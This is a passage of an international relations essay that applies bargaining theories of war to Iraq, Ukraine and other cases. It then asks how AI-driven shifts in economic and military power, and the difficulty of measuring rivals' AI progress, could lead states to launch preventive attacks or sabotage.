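The two governments also disagreed about resolve. Fearon lists the Pacific War among those that people often attribute to miscalculation, here Japan's belief that the United States wouldn't fight a long war over the South Pacific. The foreseen decline explains Japan's urgency, but its leaders didn't expect to conquer the United States, so they also needed some hope that it would settle. In Debs's model of unequal rivals, such a hope can survive even when everybody knows who is stronger.

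### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Iraq disagreed much less about who would win. After the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders had good reason to expect an easy victory over Iraq's army. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War* that the United States invaded in 2003 mainly to prevent a future shift in power. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been almost immune to American attack, and the Bush administration expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to cost far less than deterring a nuclear one.

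The United States could have had this motive without fearing that Iraq would attack it. Fearon interprets the earlier war over Kuwait in a similar way. If Iraq had controlled much more of the region's oil, it could have demanded better terms from countries that relied on that oil, so the United States had a reason to fight even if Iraq never planned to invade anyone else.

Debs and Monteiro think the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The attacks made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time, and more worried that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. In September 2002 Iraq agreed to admit UN weapons inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but the inspections gave ambiguous results. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent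 programme to make them, so the shift in power that other governments had feared was not happening.

Debs and Monteiro compare the decision to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which called for treating some unlikely disasters as if they were certain. Under their own model, by contrast, a 1 percent chance of disaster justifies a war only if the disaster would be more than 100 times as bad as the war. If the war turns out to be ten times as bad as expected, the chance of that same disaster would have to be above 10 percent.

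This arithmetic makes one of David Lake's objections particularly important. Lake points out that the administration measured success by whether it removed Saddam Hussein and failed to consider realistically what it would cost to govern Iraq afterwards. Debs and Monteiro reply that such misperceptions existed but were not necessary for the war, so they did not really cause it. That reply is unconvincing in this case because their explanation depends on American leaders expecting the war to cost little, which was one of the misperceptions.

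They have a better answer to Lake's claim that the administration was certain Iraq was developing weapons. In their view, American officials were unsure whether Iraq was developing them and doubted that they would catch a later attempt in time. Even a perfect inspection in 2003 could not have shown what Iraq would do in 2006, so Iraq would also have needed a believable way to promise not to start again.

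Lake also argues that Saddam held back from proving he had no programme, even with an invasion obviously coming, because he wanted Iran and potential Iraqi rebels to think he could still have the weapons. Debs and Monteiro object that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this can't explain why war came in 2003. They add that his plan was risky but rational. He hoped that France or Russia would oppose the invasion and, if that failed, that casualties would turn the American public against it.

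Debs suggests another reason in his later work on unequal rivals. If the United States would gain from removing Saddam whether or not he cooperated, its promise to leave a cooperative Iraq alone wasn't credible, and Saddam had little to gain by cooperating fully. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up a nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq, and NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011.

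Other scholars doubt that uncertainty about weapons explains the war at all. William Spaniel argues on Duck of Minerva that imperfect information can't be the cause, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting started. Britain's official inquiry later concluded that military action had not been a last resort. The dispute is still open. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) describes a "security school" of scholars who often see the war as an understandable mistake after the attacks of 2001, while their opponents give more weight to other motives.

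The public case for invading Iraq, and much of the private reasoning, fit the idea of a preventive war against a country that might be arming in secret. But the bargaining model only explains why the United States would attack given its beliefs about Iraq's weapons and about how many lives and how much money the war would take. It doesn't explain why the administration demanded such strong proof that Iraq was unarmed and so little evidence that losses during the occupation would be small.

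### Ukraine, 2022

Most analysts expected Russia to beat its much weaker neighbour quickly in 2022. President Putin spoke of an "invincible force", while President Zelensky called Ukrainians "indomitable". The attack on Kyiv failed, and the early fighting showed that Russia had badly underestimated how well Ukraine would resist. Debs notes that the war was still going on two years later.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine looks like a war caused by disagreement about strength, but public boasts are poor evidence of private estimates, because a leader facing an invasion has good reason to sound confident. Russia's misjudgement is much better documented than any Ukrainian optimism about defeating Russia. Still, mutual optimism doesn't require both sides to expect victory, so Russia's overconfidence could have ruled out a deal even if Ukraine had only modest hopes.

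Ukraine was also unsure whether and how Russia would attack. As Russian troops gathered on its border, it held limited exercises with 8,500 troops in November 2021, played down American warnings and didn't mobilise its army. In many models, a country in that position would have mobilised or even struck first. On the morning of the invasion, many Ukrainian units weren't in their assigned positions, and about 200 national guard soldiers were protecting an airport outside Kyiv that the Americans had identified as a likely target.

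Ukraine's leaders were cautious partly because they were unsure what kind of attack Russia was planning and when it would come. They had reason to fear a coup, an assassination or a bigger offensive in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014. Mobilising would have helped against a full invasion, but it could have damaged the economy and caused panic that would have made a coup easier. Zelensky later said that repeating the warnings would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. Russia could also have postponed its attack, leaving Ukraine with a mobilised army it couldn't afford to maintain.

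Ukraine also didn't know how much foreign support it would receive after an attack. The United States and Britain were sending some weapons, but Ukraine had no security guarantee. Provoking a stronger neighbour was more dangerous if Ukraine might have to fight alone. Western governments were reluctant to commit more to a country they expected to collapse. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

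Uncertainty can therefore make a weak state more careful without making war less likely. Ukraine's caution may even have hurt it. Mobilising would have signalled its willingness to fight, and because mobilising is expensive, Russia might have taken it more seriously than speeches. Nobody can know whether mobilising would have deterred Russia or given it an excuse to attack sooner.

A commitment problem may also have contributed to the war. Ukraine's army and its ties with NATO countries had been growing since 2014, so Russian leaders may have expected to have less influence over Ukraine later. Ukraine had little reason to believe that Russia would stop at a limited set of demands. But the Kremlin's internal records remain secret, so it is hard to tell how much the expected shift mattered. For now, the evidence that Russia misjudged Ukraine's strength is stronger.

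### Large shifts that stayed peaceful

The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, so one great power overtaking another does not always lead to war. The American economy was larger than Britain's well before 1900, and the United States then built a modern navy. The two countries had real disputes, but Britain kept adjusting the terms in America's favor. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana after an American threat in 1895. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over a canal in Central America, which let the United States build and control one alone.

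The canal was a source of power as well as a prize, because it would allow American warships to move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Britain's concession therefore made future American demands harder to resist. Bargains of this kind can fail in Powell's models, but this one didn't, and the models suggest some reasons. Economic growth changed the balance of power gradually. War would have been very damaging for Britain, which had a long Canadian border to defend and faced a growing German navy much closer to home. Britain also valued its position in Europe and India more than what the United States was likely to demand in the western hemisphere.

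Shared language, trade and similar political systems may also have made Britain less afraid of American power. The case shows that a large, foreseen shift in power isn't enough to cause war. It's hard to tell which of these factors kept the peace, since all of them would have made war less likely.

North Korea is a closer comparison with Iraq, because the same American administration faced both countries. North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme and tested a bomb in 2006, but the United States didn't invade. Debs and Monteiro explain this by comparing the damage a war would do with the size of the shift in power it would prevent. North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted terrible damage on South Korea, even in a war the United States won. Those forces already limited what the United States could do, so nuclear weapons would change the balance of power less than they would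 have in Iraq.

Suppose the United States would lose 0.3 from a preventive war with North Korea and 0.1 from one with Iraq, and would lose 0.2 if North Korea got nuclear weapons and 0.4 if Iraq did. It would then tolerate a North Korean programme even if it were certain of it, but attack Iraq if it thought the chance of a successful programme was above 25 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a government in this position could reasonably attack the rival whose programme it is less sure about. A rival's ability to retaliate makes war more damaging, so it can matter more than how fast the rival is arming.

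## How AI could change the speed and visibility of power shifts

AI could change relative capability gradually by speeding up research, and with it economic growth, which would let a country buy stronger armed forces. This takes years, and rivals can watch much of it happen. A country could also gain capability by using a new model directly, for example to break into a rival's computers. That kind of shift could be sudden and hard to see.

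### Automating research

The best-known measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

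AI companies also measure how much of their own research AI can do. *Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent, but the mix of tasks also changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

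Finishing tasks affects relative capability only if it makes the next models arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the increase.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which computing power grows at its old rate. Better software then has to supply all the extra progress, so software must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding those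 improvements, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour, so Anthropic would need four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would need ten times as much.

It is less clear whether progress will keep accelerating. Better models can do more AI research, which could produce still better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings make a self-sustaining loop moderately more likely, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop it. Suppose the next doubling of AI capability takes six months. If each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the last, capability could double any number of times within 30 months, until it reached some physical limit. If each takes a fifth longer than the last, the tenth doubling alone would take about 31 months. Nobody can yet measure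 the feedback well enough to tell which case applies.

Forecasts therefore move a lot when new evidence appears. Less than a week after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. By this they roughly mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The most bullish of them had previously given this only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher working under human supervision. OpenAI also expected overall progress to be slower than its figures on agents might suggest, because research has many bottlenecks.

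Judgement could be one of them. The research group Epoch AI found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Expert reviewers also rejected research papers written by leading agents (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Engineers can often test whether a weapon design works, so AI could still speed up weapons research more than it speeds up the choice of what to build.

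### From research to economic growth

Suppose A and B have equal economies, and then A's begins to grow by 20 percent a year while B's grows by 3 percent. After ten years the ratio of A's output to B's is

1.20^10 ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ 4.6

A's share of their combined output rises from 50 to 82 percent. In the earlier example, with growth rates of 5 and 2 percent, A's share took 20 years to reach 64 percent.

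No large economy has grown by 20 percent a year for a decade, but some economists and philosophers think AI could make even faster growth possible. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years. For most of history, more output fed more people, who came up with more ideas for raising output, so growth sped up. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do most kinds of work, a growing economy could add workers again by building more computers.

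William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely", assuming companies keep scaling up AI and nobody organises a collective slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

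Fast growth shifts the balance of power only if one country grows much faster than its rivals. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) describes how the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep doing so. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

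If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 20 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would have half of world output after about seven years and 99 percent after 37. Davidson's argument for a faster takeover relies on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The table shows why a rising growth rate matters when a rival can copy the leader. A and B start with equal economies, and B's grows by 3 percent a year until B copies A.

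| What happens | A's share after 5 years | A's share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A grows by 20% a year and B never copies it | 68% | 82% |
| A grows by 20% a year and B does the same after two years | 58% | 58% |
| A's growth rate starts at 20% and rises by 20 points a year, and B follows the same path two years later | 77% | 89% |

With fast but steady growth, a two-year delay makes B lose some ground once, but if growth keeps speeding up, B loses more ground every year, even though it eventually learns everything A knows. In the third row, A is growing by 200 percent a year by the end of the decade, so factories, power stations and mines would have to expand faster than they ever have. Davidson's conclusion also depends on how trade and copying spread the gains, and on who would get to use resources in space.

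Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think it will do so only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may design new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. If a product takes three years to design and seven to test, approve and manufacture, AI that makes design ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 years to 7.3. Getting a century of progress in a decade would require speeding up the other stages nearly as much.

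Kapoor and colleagues treat these bottlenecks as changeable, since governments can reform how they test drugs. Two countries with identical models could therefore grow at very different rates. A rival forecasting the balance of power would have to predict which government would change its rules and which businesses would reorganise, as well as which laboratory would build the best model.

### From growth to military power

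A bigger economy can pay for a stronger military, but ships take years to build and soldiers take years to train. Suppose each side's armed forces reflect the size of its economy five years earlier. In the example with growth rates of 20 and 3 percent, A's forces would be about 2.1 times as strong as B's after ten years, although its economy would be 4.6 times as large. Both sides could also foresee most of the next five years' shift. They would then have little to disagree about, but the expected shift could create a commitment problem.

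AI might also lead directly to new weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a reliable missile defence possible, so that a nuclear power could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Nobody has demonstrated either capability. Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if one side had AI far more capable than people. Other sceptics point out that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced.

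Software avoids many of these delays. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American military has already used Claude to support operations in Iran, although this doesn't show how much difference Claude made.

Cyber operations also depend mostly on software. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could help an attacker get past a rival's cyber defences and threaten the systems that leaders use to command their forces. If a new model can break into networks that the previous one couldn't, a country could gain an important cyber capability without building anything visible to satellites. But AI could also improve cybersecurity, so the attacker's advantage would be smaller if the defenders had strong models too.

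### How large is the American lead?

The United States leads China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Segal reports that the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024 and China produced 15. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's clusters of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best public American ones.

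A country can have five times as much computing power as its rival and be only a few months ahead, because AI progress is so fast. At the current doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete, a model six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long. If that length began doubling every 1.8 months, China's models would fall further behind even with the same six-month delay, completing tasks only a tenth as long.

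American export controls aim to slow China's AI progress by limiting its access to advanced chips. In Cotra's simple model, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would need five times as much research labour to improve its software at the same rate. AI can provide labour, but it also runs on chips, so a shortage would slow China both directly and by reducing the AI labour it could use to compensate.

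The controls could still fail if Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in other countries, make better ones at home or need fewer of them than expected. The controls also give those companies a reason to hide how much computing power they have, which would make the lead harder to measure.

### Why rivals may read the same evidence differently

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect governments to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Some of this disagreement would come from private information, and some from different views about evidence that both sides can see.

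Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its capacity from its size and power supply, but photographs don't show how efficient its software is. Suppose A has five times as much computing power as B, but either side's software might be up to three times as efficient as the other's. A's effective computing power could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 15 times B's. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model, answering customers' questions or planning military operations.

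The most capable AI models have not been released outside the companies that built them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress hasn't sped up much, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) If B assumes that A's models are improving at their old rate when they are improving 1.9 times as fast, then after a year B would underestimate A's best model by almost a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

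Anthropic let METR see confidential data about its research, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company may therefore hide its progress for the same reason Japan hid its war plans in 1904, which is that proof of its strength would help a competitor. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

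Governments may not know how strong their own side is either. Segal observes that private laboratories understand what models can do better than the officials who regulate the technology. Even specialists who follow the companies closely can be wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. A foreign intelligence agency would probably do worse.

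AI test scores are public, but the rate of progress they show depends on the test. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models no access to external tools. Companies may not have trained their models to work without such tools, and Epoch AI had too little early data to rule out a change in pace on that test. If A's officials relied on the three measures and B's officials relied on WeirdML V2, they could disagree about how fast A's models were improving even if neither side had secret information.

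Time horizons raise similar problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold improvements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that different ways of handling uncertainty about human completion times change the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, which could be as large as the gap between two countries. The error matters less when both countries' models take the same test, but a government can't test its rival's secret models.

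*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with AI companies' own data on the length of real tasks their models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress. The gap isn't surprising, because real tasks are messier than test questions, but either number could mislead a government about what AI would do for its army. In pieces published within about two weeks of each other, Naam says influential forecasts greatly exaggerate the pace of progress, while Cotra says a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year.

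Even if rivals agreed about the gap between their AI models, they could disagree about how much it would matter in a war. The leading AI powers have never fought each other with these systems, so they have no battles to learn from, as with the untested missile in Slantchev's example. AI also changes faster than most weapons, so by the time one side had shown what a model could do, both might be using newer ones.

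Cyber operations could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.6, but B has secretly broken into A's command network and correctly puts its own chance at 0.65. The estimates add up to 1.25, so if each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, no deal looks acceptable to both. B could correct A's mistake by revealing the break-in, but A would then repair its network.

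### How AI could make strength easier to see

AI could also help governments understand each other. It can search satellite images, intercepted messages and public records much faster than human analysts. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotional and cognitive errors that distort human decisions, and could help monitor arms control agreements.

In the earlier example of two sides tracking A's strength, raising volatility from 0.1 to 1 widened the typical gap between their estimates from 0.56 to 0.95. Each side's yearly reading had an error with a variance of 1. If AI cut that variance to 0.2 for both sides, making their readings a little more than twice as accurate, the gap would shrink to 0.55, which would offset the extra volatility. But if only A's readings improved, the gap would still be 0.82, because B's would be no more accurate than before.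 AI is much more likely to reduce disagreement if both rivals have it.

Both sides would also use AI to deceive. It can produce false reports and propaganda in large quantities, and leaders in a crisis might have very little time to make sense of all the AI-generated material. Models can also repeat the biases in their training data. Neither government has much chance to test how well a model estimates an enemy's strength, since major wars are rare.

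Espionage could keep rivals' estimates close together by revealing what each has built, and some analysts think it would also make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. Companies can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's public model, a technique called distillation. In the growth example, copying after two years kept A's share of output at 58 percent, when it would otherwise have reached 82 percent.

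Stealing the leader's models protects the follower less well if progress keeps accelerating, because a stolen model will be further behind by the time the follower can use it. The follower would also still need the computing power to run millions of copies, and officers and engineers who know how to use them. Laboratories might become harder to spy on as AI takes over their research, since fewer people would know the secrets. A leader that feared theft would have more reason to hide its best models, so espionage could make leads both shorter and harder to see.

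If rivals disagree about their present strength, more accurate intelligence from AI should help them settle. But AI might also let a declining state predict exactly when its rival would pull ahead, and in Bas and Coe's model, knowing that date can lead the state to attack when it would otherwise have waited.

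## Whether an AI lead would provoke a preventive attack

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI could attack before that lead grows too large. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the pessimistic extreme and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation at the optimistic one. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks). They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. In the same year, Burdette and three other researchers reviewed six ways AI could cause a major war and judged that it probably wouldn't cause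 one.

The disagreement is mostly about whether AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage, whether leaders would expect it to, whether an attack would prevent it, and how long the advantage would last.

### Promises that a winner could ignore

Suppose A is about to build far better AI than B's and promises not to use it against B. After an ordinary shift in power, B or other countries could still punish A for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest point out that this threat would deter A less if its advantage were decisive, because A might gain enormously from breaking its promise and other states might have no later chance to punish it. A's leaders might also change their minds once they had so much power, or lose office to people with different aims.

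In Powell's model, no shift in power is large enough to cause war if fighting would destroy half of everything. A decisive advantage could also remove this restraint, because the state that held it might be able to take everything without a costly fight.

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year, and the discount factor is 0.95, so the whole future is worth 20. If A will have a decisive advantage next year, the most it can credibly offer B is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Suppose also that B has only a 0.3 chance of winning today and that war would destroy half of everything. Fighting is then worth

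0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3

so B attacks, even though it will probably lose. War would have to destroy more than five-sixths of everything before B preferred to wait.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage before an AI lead provokes a preventive attack. In their view, a rival's powerful AI would endanger other countries whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Those countries could secretly disrupt the training of a new model or physically damage the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it could be stable if governments maintained it carefully.

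Katzke and Futerman (2025) also discuss the danger of preventive conflict, and Patell and Guest cite them for the alternative solution of not developing superintelligence at all. The bargaining models give this solution some support, because the bigger the advantage A expects from winning the race, the more reason B has to stop A.

The threat of sabotage works like B's threat to attack a weapons programme in Debs and Monteiro's model. In the earlier example, that threat deterred A as long as B missed no more than one programme in four. If a decisive advantage were worth 20 times what A would lose by being caught, B could miss no more than one in 20 and still deter A.

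*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises several objections to threats of attack. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack, so the threat might encourage a country to hurry. These objections are strongest against open military strikes. Covert sabotage needs fewer targets and carries less risk of war, but an unclear threshold would still make it hard for A to know what B would tolerate.

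### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AI would produce a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state that has them can be very hard to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure. Even if AI made A's economy many times larger, A couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed B.

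To escape this, A would need either to destroy B's nuclear weapons before B could use them or to build an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned, and A couldn't rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If the strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Backup systems could improve those odds, but B could worsen them with decoys. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer.

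A could instead use AI to break into the systems that control B's weapons, but B could disconnect those systems from outside networks. If an attack only disabled B's communications, A would still have to destroy B's weapons or overthrow its government before B repaired the damage.

Fearon argues that defence is even harder because missiles are not the only way to deliver a nuclear weapon. B could smuggle small bombs into A's territory or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

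Nuclear weapons wouldn't protect B from every demand. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. B would accept a very high risk to survive but not to keep a small, distant island, so a better-armed A might still win disputes over less important territory. In the bargaining model, A's lead would move some borders without reducing B's share to zero.

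Fearon makes a strong case that a lead in AI would not automatically give a country control over its nuclear rivals. His case is weaker if AI progresses very fast, because much of it relies on B taking countermeasures in time. President Putin announced Poseidon in 2018, 16 years after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. B could deploy decoys or move its launchers much sooner than it could build a new weapon, but it would have to notice the danger first. Fearon accepts that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because governments might panic.

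Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, since A would have to limit the damage from B's retaliation to a level A could bear. No peacetime test could settle this completely. It would be useful to know whether AI helps navies find submarines in exercises, and whether the submarines' owners can prevent this by operating them differently. But navies would keep such results secret, so two governments could still disagree about them.

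### What a leader would have to believe

Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for the risk of a preventive attack than what AI can actually do, so a leader might attack to stop a technology that would never have worked. Mueller adds that a leader with a motive to attack must still decide that using force is a good idea despite the risks.

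Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose B would lose everything it values if all three were true, and that an attack would halve this danger. The table shows the largest share of everything it values that B would give up to carry out the attack. Each percentage is conditional on everything to its left being true.

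| B's view | Advantage is possible | A will get it | A will use it against B | Total danger | Highest price B would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced of all three | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 36% |
| Unsure of all three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Doubts the technology | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| Mostly trusts A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16% | 8% |

If the attack had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that destroyed everything B valued, only the convinced leader would order it. If the attack removed only a tenth of the danger, even that leader would not order it. B would therefore need to hold several strong beliefs at once before risking a major war, which supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. But the risk could rise even if B's doubts only weakened, and the same new evidence might weaken more than one of them.

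There is some evidence that people in government believe an AI lead could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Slogans are weak evidence of what a leader would risk a war over. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and then put it to better use. In that case, an attack that destroyed the companies' research would hurt China too. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, a program that Google-owned DeepMind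 built to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

Expensive or risky actions would be better evidence than speeches. A government that moved its data centres underground, or put its nuclear forces on higher alert after a rival released a new model, would probably be taking the threat seriously.

The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. Officials need to understand what powerful AI could do, but the more seriously they take it, the more reason they may see to attack a rival's programme. Keeping them ignorant would do little to help, because a leader who learned about the danger late would have less time to negotiate.

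### Would an attack stop the rival?

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI industry has no single building like that to bomb. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models and the people who work on them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, threats or assassins.

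The variety of possible targets helps both sides. A can survive the loss of one data centre by using others, and might store copies of a trained model in several places. But B can look for the weakest point, so protecting most of the industry might achieve little if B could still cut off the electricity. A campaign against hundreds of targets would also bring very different losses from a single cyberattack on a training run.

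The convinced leader in the table faces a 73 percent danger. An operation that removed only 2 percent of that danger would be worth up to about 1.5 percent of everything the leader values. If B could attempt this secretly and without losing much, the attempt might be worthwhile even though it would probably fail. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation are less effective at deterring an attack that A can't trace. Limited sabotage therefore seems considerably more likely than a deliberate war, although A might respond to sabotage by escalating.

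The value of a delay depends on how close the race is. The best Chinese models are months behind the best public American ones, so a strike that delayed American companies by six months might eliminate that gap, though perhaps not the gap between unreleased models. If A were years ahead, or could rebuild quickly, the same strike would achieve much less.

How quickly companies recover from the accidental loss of a large data centre could provide some evidence of how much a limited strike would achieve. If they could soon resume training elsewhere, such strikes would look less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue for a similar reason that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. Greater resilience would give rivals less to gain by attacking, but it would also make a real lead harder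 to stop, so a rival that was already frightened might attack before the defences were ready.

### How long would a lead last?

If B expects to catch up with A within a year, it has less reason to start a war to stop A, because a year of bad terms is a small loss compared with permanent domination. Patell and Guest similarly argue that if A's advantage will be temporary, B needs to trust A's promises only until the advantage disappears.

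But a temporary lead gives A a stronger reason to attack, because A would expect to lose its advantage. Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

Bas and Coe's model of new weapons gives one reason an AI lead might result in a preventive attack. In the earlier example, a side whose new weapon raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 would attack if its rival had more than a 14 percent chance per year of catching up. If the weapon made victory certain and the costs of war stayed the same, that threshold would fall to about 1.4 percent, because a leader that is sure to win gives up little by fighting and would lose a great deal if its rival caught up.

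This assumes that B can't do much damage. Even with a weapon that raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, A would never attack if the combined costs of war were at least 0.5, no matter how likely B was to catch up. If Fearon is right that AI won't protect A from nuclear retaliation, the costs could easily be that high. His argument therefore weakens the motives for both kinds of preventive war, since B has less reason to fear A's lead and A has less reason to use it before B catches up.

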